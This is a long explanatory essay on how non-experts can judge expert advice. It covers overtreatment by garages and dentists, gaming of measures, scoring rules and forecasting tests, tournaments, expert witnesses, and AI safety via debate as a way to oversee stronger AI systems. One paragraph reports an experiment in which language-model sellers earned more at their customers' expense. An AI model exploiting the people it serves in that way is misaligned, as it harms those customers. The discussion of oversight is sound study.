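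Verifiability may have worked less well than expected because customers need to know so much to benefit from it. To recognise honest prices, a driver has to know what each repair costs the garage, and drivers rarely do. With liability, the driver only has to notice that the car still doesn't work. But somebody has to establish that the garage is at fault, and if the case goes to court, the judge may need an expert witness.

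Liability also does little to prevent unnecessary treatment that is done well. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. If a dentist had put a sound filling in a healthy tooth, the patient would have seen no reason to complain. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment, so a patient could be more cautious about a recommendation from a dentist with a short wait.

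Sellers seem to overcharge more when the customer isn't the one paying. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) had computers repaired at ordinary shops. The average bill was about €70, and it rose by more than 80% when the shop learnt that an insurer would pay. The increase came mainly from fitting unnecessary parts and charging for too many hours.

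Some of these experiments now use AI systems as sellers. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, compared markets in which the experts were people with markets in which they were large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The all-human markets were generally more efficient, partly because some human experts cared about their customers. The AI experts earned more, at the customers' expense. When human experts could instead delegate to an AI system and choose its objective, many chose one that took the customers' interests into account. These markets did better than all-human ones if customers could see the objective, but not if it was hidden.

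One reason a procedure can be easier to trust than a person is that its owner can disclose its objective, whereas a garage cannot publish its mechanic's motives. However, customers outside a laboratory would also need to know that the procedure actually pursues that objective.

### Leaving the choice of values to a process

Drivers and dental patients know what they want, but some writers on AI have proposed using a procedure to settle part of that question too. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggested that a very powerful AI system should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as those wishes agree. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) calls the general approach indirect normativity. The designers specify a process for working out which values the system should pursue, instead of choosing the values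 themselves. They have good reason to do this, because people in every earlier century held moral views that now seem badly wrong, and the designers' own views probably contain mistakes too.

But nobody can test such a process on past cases, because there are no records of what people would have wanted if they had known more. The designers have to decide whose wishes count, which changes to a person's mind would be improvements, and what the process should do when wishes conflict. These are moral questions, so the designers need some of the moral competence they hope to get from the process.

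They may not need much of it. People can agree that someone decides better when she is well informed without agreeing on what she would decide, just as Nguyen's lecturer could recognise Samantha's good judgement before he could match it. Checking the result is harder. Yudkowsky considered letting a "Last Judge" look at it and veto it. A judge who vetoes whatever offends his present values may reject a real moral improvement, but it is unclear how else he could recognise a disaster. Even if the designers are satisfied with the process, Estlund's second problem remains, because everyone else would have to live with the result.

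### When people aim at the measure

People adapt to a procedure once their pay or reputation depends on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them to control people. Porter writes, for example, that Donald Trump realised during the Covid pandemic that he could lower the measured number of cases by having fewer people tested. This would have lowered the figure even as the disease spread faster.

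Published death rates for surgeons can have a similar effect. Suppose a good surgeon operates on 100 healthier patients and 100 sicker ones, and loses one of the healthier and nine of the sicker. Her death rate is 5%. A worse surgeon would lose 2% of healthier patients and 12% of sicker patients, but he accepts only the healthier ones, so his death rate is 2%. A novice who compares the two rates will choose the worse surgeon, and sicker patients will have fewer surgeons to choose from.

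Statisticians can adjust for how ill patients were, but only if the illness appears in the records, and surgeons can see more than the records show. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied what happened when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. They concluded that doctors and hospitals began to avoid sicker patients, and that the policy worsened health on balance, especially for those patients.

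Some procedures are much harder to exploit in this way. A cake-cutter who wants the most cake still does best to cut evenly if she doesn't know which piece her sister prefers. Someone who only wants to get a proof past Lean still has to supply a valid proof, though he may prove an easier theorem and describe it as a harder one. Death rates among surgeons' patients are easier to exploit because surgeons can lower them without getting any better at surgery.

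A hospital could make its measure harder to exploit by keeping part of it secret, or by having inspectors review a random sample of cases in detail. But patients can't check the secret part, and if they rely on the inspectors, they need a reason to believe the inspectors are competent and honest.

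## Testing advisers without knowing their field

A farmer who knows no meteorology gets forecasts from several weather services every morning. He can't judge their methods, but by evening he knows whether it rained. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about what he can and can't learn from this, and their results apply to anyone who relies on advisers and sees only their advice and the outcomes.

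### Calibration

When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A farmer can check this by grouping past days by forecast and counting the wet days in each group. *Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's results for pundits' forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave good outcomes a probability of 65%, but only 15% of them happened. Pessimists gave bad outcomes a probability of 70%, but only 12% of them happened. A reader who knows no economics can see that both groups were far too confident.

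Bad calibration is good evidence that something is wrong, but good calibration is poor evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, compare two forecasters, here called Anna and Ben, in a place where wet and dry days alternate:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain | dry | rain | dry | |
| Anna | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
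| Ben | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days to which Ben gives 50%. But Ben's forecasts are useless for deciding when to cut hay. The Brier score, here the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, separates the two because it is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the actual frequency of rain on the days it was used. The refinement score measures how mixed the weather was on days with the same forecast. Lower is better for both. Foster and Hart think that refinement reveals expertise and that testers should therefore use the Brier score instead of calibration alone.

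Even the Brier score can hide expertise. Suppose Clara gives a 90% chance of rain on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains on 60% of her "90%" days and 20% of her "10%" days. Her Brier score is 0.25, the same as Ben's, but unlike Ben, she can tell wetter days from drier ones. A farmer who reads her "90%" as 60% and her "10%" as 20% will score 0.20 without learning any meteorology. Foster and Hart prove that people can make such corrections as the forecasts arrive, without knowing the frequencies in advance.

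### Rewarding honest forecasts

If the farmer pays for forecasts by their score, he needs a rule that doesn't tempt forecasters to misreport what they believe. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report gives the best expected score. The Brier score is proper. Suppose Clara believes the chance of rain is 70% and reports *r*. Her expected penalty is:

0.7 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.3 × *r*²

Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports the 70% she believes, 0.25 if she plays safe with 50%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain of rain. In general, if she believes the chance is *p* and reports *r*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports *p*.

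A scoring rule can look just as sensible but reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, Clara would expect to lose 0.42 by honestly reporting 70% but only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

A proper scoring rule gives Clara a reason to report what she believes, but her beliefs may still be wrong. Her score also depends on how hard her questions are. Anyone can get an excellent score in the Sahara by forecasting no rain every day, so the farmer should compare forecasters on the same days.

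### Doing almost as well as the best adviser

Suppose 100 services each tell the farmer every morning whether to cut hay, and he has no idea which is best. The computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised a method called Hedge for this situation. Elad Hazan's textbook, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), sets it out in steps like these:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
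2. Each round, pick an adviser at random, with a probability proportional to the adviser's weight, and follow their advice.
3. Once the outcome is known, give every adviser a loss between 0 and 1, including those not followed.
4. Multiply each adviser's weight by *e* to the power of −η × loss, where η is a fixed number that controls how fast the weights change.
5. Start the next round with the new weights.

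According to *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022), Freund and Schapire proved a guarantee for this method. With *N* advisers, *T* rounds and the right choice of η:

expected total loss ≤ best adviser's total loss + √((*T*/2) ln *N*)

For 100 advisers and 1,000 rounds, the last term is about 48. If the best service gives bad advice on 100 mornings out of 1,000, the farmer can expect to follow bad advice on at most about 148. The right η here is about 0.19, so each bad recommendation cuts a service's weight by about 17%. A service that has made 20 more mistakes than a rival has about 2% of the rival's weight.

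The proof tracks the advisers' total weight, which starts at *N* and can never fall below the best adviser's own weight, *e* to the power of −η × (the best adviser's total loss). Whenever the farmer's expected loss is large, the advisers who hold most of the weight are doing badly, so the total falls sharply. His expected losses therefore can't grow far beyond the best adviser's, because the total would then fall below that minimum. The full calculation shows that his expected total loss is at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8 more than the best adviser's. The best choice of η makes these two terms equal, at about 24 each in the example.

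*From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on economic forecasting, points out that the guarantee holds for any sequence of losses. The random choice in step 2 makes this possible. Suppose two services always disagree. If the farmer chose between them by a fixed rule, the weather could happen to prove his choice wrong 1,000 times out of 1,000, although the better service would be wrong at most 500 times. If he chooses at random, the weather can't consistently go against his choice.

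Adding 9,900 charlatans to the 100 services would raise the bound only from 48 to about 68. If the farmer instead hired whoever had a perfect record, a crowd of guessers would include plenty who had one by luck. Hedge works better because the farmer keeps scoring advisers after he starts to follow them, and gives lucky guessers less weight once they start making mistakes.

But the farmer can score services he didn't follow only because the weather is the same whichever service he listens to. A patient can't score a treatment he turned down, because he never sees how it would have worked. Hedge also needs many rounds. With 100 services and only ten mornings, the bound is about 4.8, so the farmer might do little better than tossing a coin even if one service is perfect. The guarantee is also useful only if at least one adviser is good. If the best of the 100 services is wrong on 450 mornings,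 the farmer may be wrong on 498.

### Why a single forecaster can fake a test

Now suppose there is only one service, and the farmer wants to know whether its forecaster knows anything about the weather. Passing a calibration test over a few years wouldn't show this, because Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass.

Forecasting can be treated as a game against an opponent called Nature, which chooses the weather. If a forecaster uses a fixed method, Nature can send rain whenever he gives it less than a 50% chance and keep the day dry otherwise, so his forecasts are always badly wrong. But if he chooses his forecasts partly at random, he can make his calibration score shrink towards zero whatever the weather does, even if Nature takes account of his past forecasts.

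The farmer might look for patterns that a calibration test misses. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, but the farmer can check the days that follow two dry ones and find that it always rains. Adding checks like this doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster who knows which checks to expect can pass them all. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (2001) shows that this is possible even if the checks include every calibration test that a computer could run, though no computer could carry out the forecaster's method in that case.

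Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a more general result about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of days. If such a test gives anyone who reports the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also get at least a 95% chance by randomising their forecasts, whatever the weather does.

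Someone who knows nothing about weather can pass a one-day test of forecasting by saying that the chance of rain is 50%. A true expert will sometimes say the same, and if the test failed her whenever it then rained, she would fail half the time. The test therefore has to pass a forecast of 50% in any weather. In a longer test, saying 50% every day may not be enough, because a month of rain would count against that forecast.

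To prove that some other strategy will work, Sandroni uses a game in which the forecaster wins if he passes the test and Nature wins if he fails. If Nature had to move first, it would announce the probabilities with which it will choose the weather. It could also use a lottery to pick between several sets of probabilities, but the forecaster could combine these into a single chance of rain for each day. So whatever Nature announced, he could report the true chance of rain each day and pass at least 95% of the time.

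The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, implies that in a game like this it doesn't matter who moves first, as long as both players can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that wins at least 95% of the time even if he commits to it before Nature moves. He needs to know the test to work out this strategy, but he doesn't need to know anything about the weather. Keeping the test secret may not help much, because he can treat a secret test as a lottery over tests he knows, as Foster and Vohra note.

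Fines don't deter ignorant forecasters either. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) imagine a tester who pays experts for their theories but fines them if the test rejects the theory. Suppose the payment is £1,000 and the fine is £10,000. A true expert with a 5% chance of failing expects to pay £500 in fines, so he accepts. An ignorant forecaster can keep his chance of failing to the same 5%, so he accepts too. Any fine large enough to deter him would also deter some true experts.

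### Ways round the impossibility

These proofs depend on assumptions that a tester can sometimes avoid. One is that only one forecaster is being tested, which a tester can avoid by comparing two. Suppose Anna says 80% every day and Ben says 50%, and the farmer compares their forecasts with what happened. Starting from even odds, each wet day multiplies the odds in Anna's favour by 1.6 (80/50), and each dry day multiplies them by 0.4 (20/50). If it rains on 24 days out of 30, the odds in her favour reach about 325 to 1. If Anna's probabilities are correct, Ben has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting ahead of her by 20 to 1, even if he changes his forecasts.

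Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein designed a test that compares two forecasters. According to Foster and Vohra, it can tell an informed expert from an uninformed one in a fixed time, if one of the two is informed. If neither is, the result shows at most which of them did better. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that forecasters who are all ignorant can still pass a comparative test meant to select someone who knows the truth.

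A tester can also restrict the theories he accepts. Suppose the farmer knows that every day has the same chance of rain, and he makes the forecaster name it in advance. If the forecaster says 70% and it rains on 500 days out of 1,000, the farmer can reject him. The minimax proof fails under this restriction because Nature can toss a coin to choose between a 30% and a 70% daily chance of rain. No single fixed chance describes that process, so the forecaster cannot give a true answer within the rules. But if the farmer is wrong about the climate, he will reject a true expert whose forecasts change with the seasons. He therefore needs to know something about the weather, though much less than a forecaster does.

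The proofs also set no limit on how much computing a fraud can use. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. The tester can check the factors by multiplying them, as with 83 and 97 for 8,051. To be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster would need an efficient way to find the factors of large numbers, and computer scientists doubt that one exists for ordinary computers. A fraud who could pass in principle may therefore need more computing than is practical.

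Unlimited time doesn't help the tester on its own. Shmaya (2008) proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass practically any test that uses only his forecasts and the outcomes, even if the test can run forever. Olszewski and Sandroni built a test that he can't be sure of passing, but it requires him to provide a complete theory at the start, including what he would have forecast after outcomes that didn't occur. Foster and Vohra note that this kind of test can take an extremely long time to reject an ignorant forecaster.

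Hedge doesn't conflict with any of these results, because it doesn't test whether an adviser knows the true probabilities and only keeps the farmer's losses close to the best adviser's. If all his advisers are ignorant, he will follow ignorant advice, and the guarantee will still hold. An ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test when tested alone, but he can't stop a better forecaster from having smaller losses. Suppose wet and dry days alternate and the farmer uses squared errors as losses. Ben then loses 0.25 a day and Anna loses nothing, so with the η used above, Ben's weight is under 1% of Anna's after 100 days.

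Olszewski and Peski (2009) observe in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* that research on testing experts usually doesn't specify what a tester gains by learning whether an expert is informed. The farmer mainly wants dry hay. If following Hedge gets him dry hay, he doesn't need to know who understands the weather, and P3 is false for him.

### When nobody learns the answer

The man with two doctors will never see the outcomes that these methods need. He could ask many specialists and follow the majority, but the majority may be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking people both for their own answer and for an estimate of how many others will give each answer. One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

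Suppose 65% say yes, but on average people expected 75% to say so. Then "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, because 35% gave it when people expected only 25%. The method picks "no" even though most people said yes. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital tend to realise that many others don't, so they expect a lot of wrong answers, whereas people who think it is Philadelphia usually have no reason to expect much disagreement.

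The method works if people have roughly the same idea of how others would answer in each case. Suppose they all think that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% if it weren't. Those who are unsure will predict something in between, so the average prediction will be between 65% and 90%. If Philadelphia is the capital, 90% will say yes, which is more than predicted. If it isn't, only 65% will say yes, so the correct answer, "no", will also be more popular than predicted.

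Cranks can break this assumption, because they also know that they are in a minority. If 5% of people say that the moon landings were faked, and the public expects only 3% to say so, "faked" is surprisingly popular. The method can also only bring out knowledge that a minority already has, so if no specialist knows which treatment would suit the patient, asking 200 of them to predict one another's answers won't reveal it.

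People also need a reason to answer honestly. In peer prediction, a tester who can't check the answers pays each person according to how well their report fits other people's. Suppose two radiologists read the same scans, half of which show a tumour, and each is independently right 80% of the time. A hospital pays each of them £1 whenever they agree. If one radiologist sees a tumour and her colleague is honest, there is a 68% chance that he will report one too, so she earns more on average by reporting it.

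But if both always report "no tumour", they agree on all 100 scans without having to look at any. Neither can gain by changing only her own reports, so this is a Nash equilibrium too. Economists call such equilibria uninformative, because the reports don't depend on the scans.

The hospital could take the rate at which the two radiologists' reports match on the same scan and subtract the rate at which they match on different scans. Honest radiologists would then score 0.18 per scan (0.68 − 0.50), and those who always report "no tumour" would score zero. But two radiologists who report a tumour on every odd-numbered scan and no others would score 0.5 (1 − 0.5), more than the honest pair, because the payment rewards agreement on anything that varies from scan to scan. Honest radiologists who trained under the same professor could also score well by repeating the same mistakes.

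### Hidden questions with known answers

If a hospital knows from biopsies which patients had tumours, it can mix some of their scans in with the new ones its radiologists read. The radiologists can't tell which scans are tests, so they have a reason to take care with all of them. Someone who can't read scans can mark the test by comparing the radiologists' answers with the known results. Suppose the hospital hides 20 test scans and sets a pass mark of 16. A radiologist who reads 90% of scans correctly has about a 96% chance of passing, while one who reads 60% correctly has about a 5% chance.

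Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, used this method on experts checking AI-written research reports. The experts were PhD-level specialists in subjects such as public health and control theory. Each worked on questions from an area in which they had published peer-reviewed research. A quarter of the claims they checked were hidden tests, and they knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

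The researchers needed little knowledge of the subjects to write the tests. They wrote false claims by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. They then only had to confirm that the change made the sentence false. For true claims, they chose narrow statements, such as a single statistic, and checked them against the cited source.

Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they had reported high confidence. About four in five of the claims were false, so rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%. The experts must therefore have accepted many false claims. A tester should report separate scores for true and false items, because a checker who rejects everything can still get a high overall score.

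The experts then reviewed verdicts from three increasingly capable AI systems in turn. When a system disagreed with the current verdict, an expert compared the evidence on both sides and decided whether to change the verdict. After the third system, 90.9% of the verdicts on test claims were correct. The experts kept a correct verdict despite a wrong system's disagreement on 13.3% of the test claims, and a wrong system misled them on only 2.8%. Since they reopened claims only when a system disagreed, the study doesn't show how much rechecking claims without AI would have helped.

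A known-answer test is good evidence only about questions like those in the test. Huang and colleagues could plant only errors they could recognise, so an expert could pass and still miss a mistake that only a better specialist would notice. Testing a doctor on old scans could show whether she finds tumours, but not whether she recommends the right treatment for them.

### What a tournament win is evidence of

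Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because nobody knows the answers when the forecasters make their predictions. This matters especially for AI systems, which may have seen the answers to older questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, casts doubt on results from questions that have already been resolved, partly because information about the answers can leak into the tests.

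On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants forecast such things as the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres.

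Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, developed the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. A delegator who judged by reputation or funding would probably have chosen one of the startups. The leaderboard gave a delegator reason to choose Liang's system without understanding how it worked or knowing anything about oil.

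One win isn't very strong evidence, though, because luck helps decide who comes first among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares recent Cup results to exhibition matches. Liang's system was also leading a separate tournament for AI systems, which is better evidence because a lucky forecaster would be unlikely to do well in both.

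A forecaster can also earn a good record by copying. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in past tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024. Good Judgment has an interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute had itself acknowledged this limitation and planned a new round for the autumn.

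Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, where prices reflect how likely bettors think an event is. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' forecasts on these questions with the market prices they had received. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price and none had clearly beaten it, not even the superforecasters, so these questions may be a poor way to detect skill beyond the market's. A system that copies the price is still a reliable source, but a delegator could look up the price himself.

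### How far a record carries over

A delegator usually wants advice on a question that hasn't been in any tournament. Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that, on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the superforecasters had done about as well as the specialists, and both had done much better than educated members of the public.

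Despite the superforecasters' records, both groups underestimated AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a disagreement about how much such errors should count. Some experts argue that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a forecaster who underestimates ten of them has made one mistake, not ten. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI. The forecasters' records are still a good guide to their next forecast about AI if the first explanation is right, but a poor one if the second is.

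An adviser's record on one type of question may also be a poor guide to how they do on another. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before the blog post, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems have improved since, but the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted still thought they were worse at this than top superforecasters. Long-range questions are even harder to test, because scientists would have to wait decades for the results, whereas the Metaculus Cup covers only four months.

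A forecaster can correctly predict what will happen without knowing which choice is better. Patients who choose surgery may be younger and fitter than those who choose radiation, so a forecaster could correctly predict that they will live longer even if surgery is no better. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and check whether an AI system predicted the difference it made. They don't yet know how well success at these predictions carries over to real life.

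The man with two doctors wants to know how each treatment would affect his next ten years, and nobody can test that directly because he can't live those years twice. But a hospital could test part of what he needs to know. Before each treatment, it could ask the doctor to estimate the chance that the patient will be incontinent a year later. It could then publish her Brier score alongside the score she would have got by giving every patient the average risk. If both of his doctors had good scores on patients like him, he could ask each to forecast the outcome of her own treatment and compare the two forecasts.

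## Experts arguing before a non-expert judge

Each of the man's two doctors knows enough medicine to find mistakes in the other's advice that he would miss. If they had a reason to look for those mistakes and could show them to him, their rivalry might make up for some of the medical knowledge he lacks. Choosing the doctor who argues better is a weak test, because a fluent debater can be wrong. But one doctor might also point to something in the other's advice that the man can check for himself.

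### Expert witnesses

English and American courts have long relied on this kind of rivalry. Each side calls its own experts, lawyers question the other side's, and a judge or jury decides whom to believe. Courts once used experts in other ways, such as picking jurors who knew the relevant trade or asking skilled people to advise the court directly. In 1901 Learned Hand, an American lawyer who later became a famous judge, complained that the newer practice of letting each side call experts left juries to settle the questions on which experts disagreed. Courts called experts because jurors didn't know the subject, so the jurors couldn't tell which expert was right. Saks (2023) credits Hand with the most famous statement of this "expert dilemma", and thinks that judging the witnesses' credibility instead is "more of an illusion than a solution".

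Letting each side choose its own expert can also hide how much experts agree. Suppose 95 of 100 toxicologists think a chemical is harmless and five think it is dangerous. If each side hires one who supports its case, the jury sees an even split. Some witnesses may say whatever they are hired to say. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, quotes the US Supreme Court's 1858 remark that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount".

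Hand wanted neutral experts to advise the jury on the science. This would stop each side from searching for a favorable witness, but somebody would still have to choose the neutral experts, and if the field was divided, that choice could decide the case.

American judges have instead tried to keep unsound science away from juries. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), an appeals court agreed that a murder defendant couldn't use a blood-pressure test that supposedly detected lies, because the test had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. According to the legal scholar Beecher-Monas, general acceptance remained the only standard for scientific testimony for over 70 years. A judge can apply this standard without assessing the science, but has to decide whose acceptance counts. If only people who give lie-detector tests for a living count, the tests will probably meet the standard.

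In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to look at the science themselves. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, says they should consider, among other things, whether anyone can test the theory, whether it has passed peer review, and a technique's error rate. Issues in Science and Technology's *Expert Testimony* describes how this and two later decisions made the judge a gatekeeper who controls what expert evidence the jury hears.

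An error rate is evidence a non-expert can use. If a laboratory has matched 1,000 samples of known origin and got 30 wrong, a judge can understand that without knowing any chemistry. But she may not be able to tell whether those samples were as difficult as the one in her case. A judge who must decide whether to admit scientific evidence, but doesn't know the science, has the same problem as the jury. Beecher-Monas argues that many judges avoid the science and fall back on rules of convenience, which leads them to reject sound evidence and admit baseless evidence.

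### Whether a jury's choice can be rational

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, Brewer imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Neither group can convince the other, so somebody suggests having a dozen non-mathematicians listen to both and decide. This seems absurd, but courts settle scientific disputes in much the same way.

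Brewer argues that jurors can't judge the content of expert testimony, so they must rely on signs such as credentials and demeanour. When both witnesses have good credentials, the remaining signs are weak evidence of who is right. A jury that picks the right expert in this way has only been lucky, and Brewer thinks it is unjust for a court to take someone's money or freedom on that basis. He therefore favours giving such decisions to people with both scientific competence and legal authority.

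His example is as hard as possible for a jury, because nearly every step of Wiles's proof is esoteric. Expert witnesses often disagree partly about things that jurors can check, such as whether a technician mixed up two samples. Courts also have a rule that jurors in a criminal trial should acquit if they can't tell which expert is right about a crucial point. This rule protects innocent defendants and lets jurors reach a verdict rationally without knowing the answer, but it doesn't make them any better at finding the truth.

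### When rivals can prove what they say

In 1986, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when competition between interested parties brings out the truth. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose a judge has to decide how much an insurer owes a shopkeeper after a fire. The shopkeeper wants the largest possible award and the insurer wants the smallest. Both have copies of records showing that the lost stock was worth £60,000. If the judge is inclined to award £40,000, the shopkeeper gains by producing receipts for stock the judge has overlooked. If the judge is inclined to award £80,000, the insurer gains by producing invoices for stock the shopkeeper had already sold. £60,000 is the only award at which neither side has anything useful to add. The judge can reach it without knowing the trade or even suspecting that anyone is hiding something.

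Having experts argue before a non-expert judge works when their interests are opposed, because whatever mistake the judge is about to make, one of the experts would prefer the right decision and has the evidence to prove it to her. When their interests aren't opposed, it can fail. For example, two drug companies selling similar medicines that both damage the heart may argue for months about which works better and never mention the harm.

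Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a sophisticated judge may not need rival experts. If a car seller won't show the service record, a suspicious buyer can assume the worst, so a seller with a good record will show it. But the buyer has to know that such records exist and what the seller stands to gain. Rivalry is most useful to a novice because a well-informed opponent may know what to ask for when the novice doesn't.

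### When advisers cannot prove it

Much expert advice is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that the expert gives it without sacrificing or proving anything. A second adviser can still help, even one with the same interests as the first.

Suppose a homeowner can't tell whether a wall is damp. Two builders will each earn £1,000 if he orders a full treatment and £200 if he only has the wall painted. A builder asked alone would always say "damp". So the homeowner asks them separately and tells them that he will hire neither if they disagree, which means he doesn't have to find out which one lied. If the wall is dry and one builder says so, the other earns £200 by agreeing and nothing by lying. If the wall is damp, each earns £1,000 by telling the truth. Neither can gain by being the only one to lie, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

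Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, proved a general result about two experts with the same interests who choose what evidence to collect and then report to a decision-maker. In one equilibrium, both experts collect the same evidence and report it truthfully, because the decision-maker can respond to a disagreement in a way that neither expert likes.

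The builders can defeat the homeowner by colluding. If both say "damp" about every wall, they never disagree and each earns £1,000. A perfectly rational homeowner would realise that their reports had become meaningless, but a real one might take their agreement as confirmation that the walls are damp.

Atakan and colleagues describe two results on timing by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, who studied a pair of perfectly informed advisers. The advisers may reveal the whole truth if they report at the same time, but there is no equilibrium in which they do so if the second speaks after hearing the first. For example, a builder who has heard his rival say "damp" can safely repeat it. Expert witnesses are in a similar position when they know what the other side's expert has said.

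Krishna and Morgan also found that when advisers speak in turn, a second adviser adds nothing if both are biased in the same direction, but helps if their biases are opposed. The man's two doctors have opposed biases about surgery and radiation, but they may share a bias in favour of treatment. Some men with early prostate cancer can have it monitored instead, and a surgeon and a radiation oncologist arguing over treatments might never mention this.

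The homeowner's method also depends on the builders having examined the same evidence. If each takes his own reading of the wall and is independently right 90% of the time, two honest builders will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the homeowner will punish them even though neither lied. Experts who saw the same evidence are therefore more useful for catching a liar, whereas the earlier advice about second opinions favours experts who looked separately, because they are more useful for finding out whether a claim is true.

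Even honest experts can choose evidence that suits them. In an example from Atakan and colleagues, the decision-maker is initially 45% confident in a claim, and the experts choose a test that will move this to either 30% or 60%. They report the result truthfully, but would have wanted to lie if they had chosen a test that settled the question. Comparing their reports therefore keeps them honest about what they found, but doesn't make them choose the test that would help the decision-maker most.

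### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning. The method is meant to work even when the judge could never follow the whole argument, and it depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

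One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a huge range. In a small version, Alice says there are 26 primes between 1 and 100 (there are 25), and Bob says she is wrong. Alice has to split the range in two and say how many primes each part contains. Bob picks the part he thinks she miscounted, and she has to split that part too.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True number | How Alice splits it |
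|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 89–94, 2 in 95–100 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 95–97, 0 in 98–100 |
| 95–97 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 95–95, 1 in 96–97 |
| 95 | 1 | 0 | |

Alice has ended up claiming that 95 is prime. The judge can see that it is 5 × 19, so Bob wins. The judge only had to check that each pair of claims added up and then test one number, without ever seeing the true numbers. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false claim to attack. For a range of a billion numbers, the same procedure would take only about 30 splits.

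The same idea works for less mathematical questions. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the point the debaters have reached, not everything about both places. But he may feel sure too early. He might have settled on Alaska after Alice's objection because he hadn't heard of the express service. So the debate should stop only when one debater has nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind.

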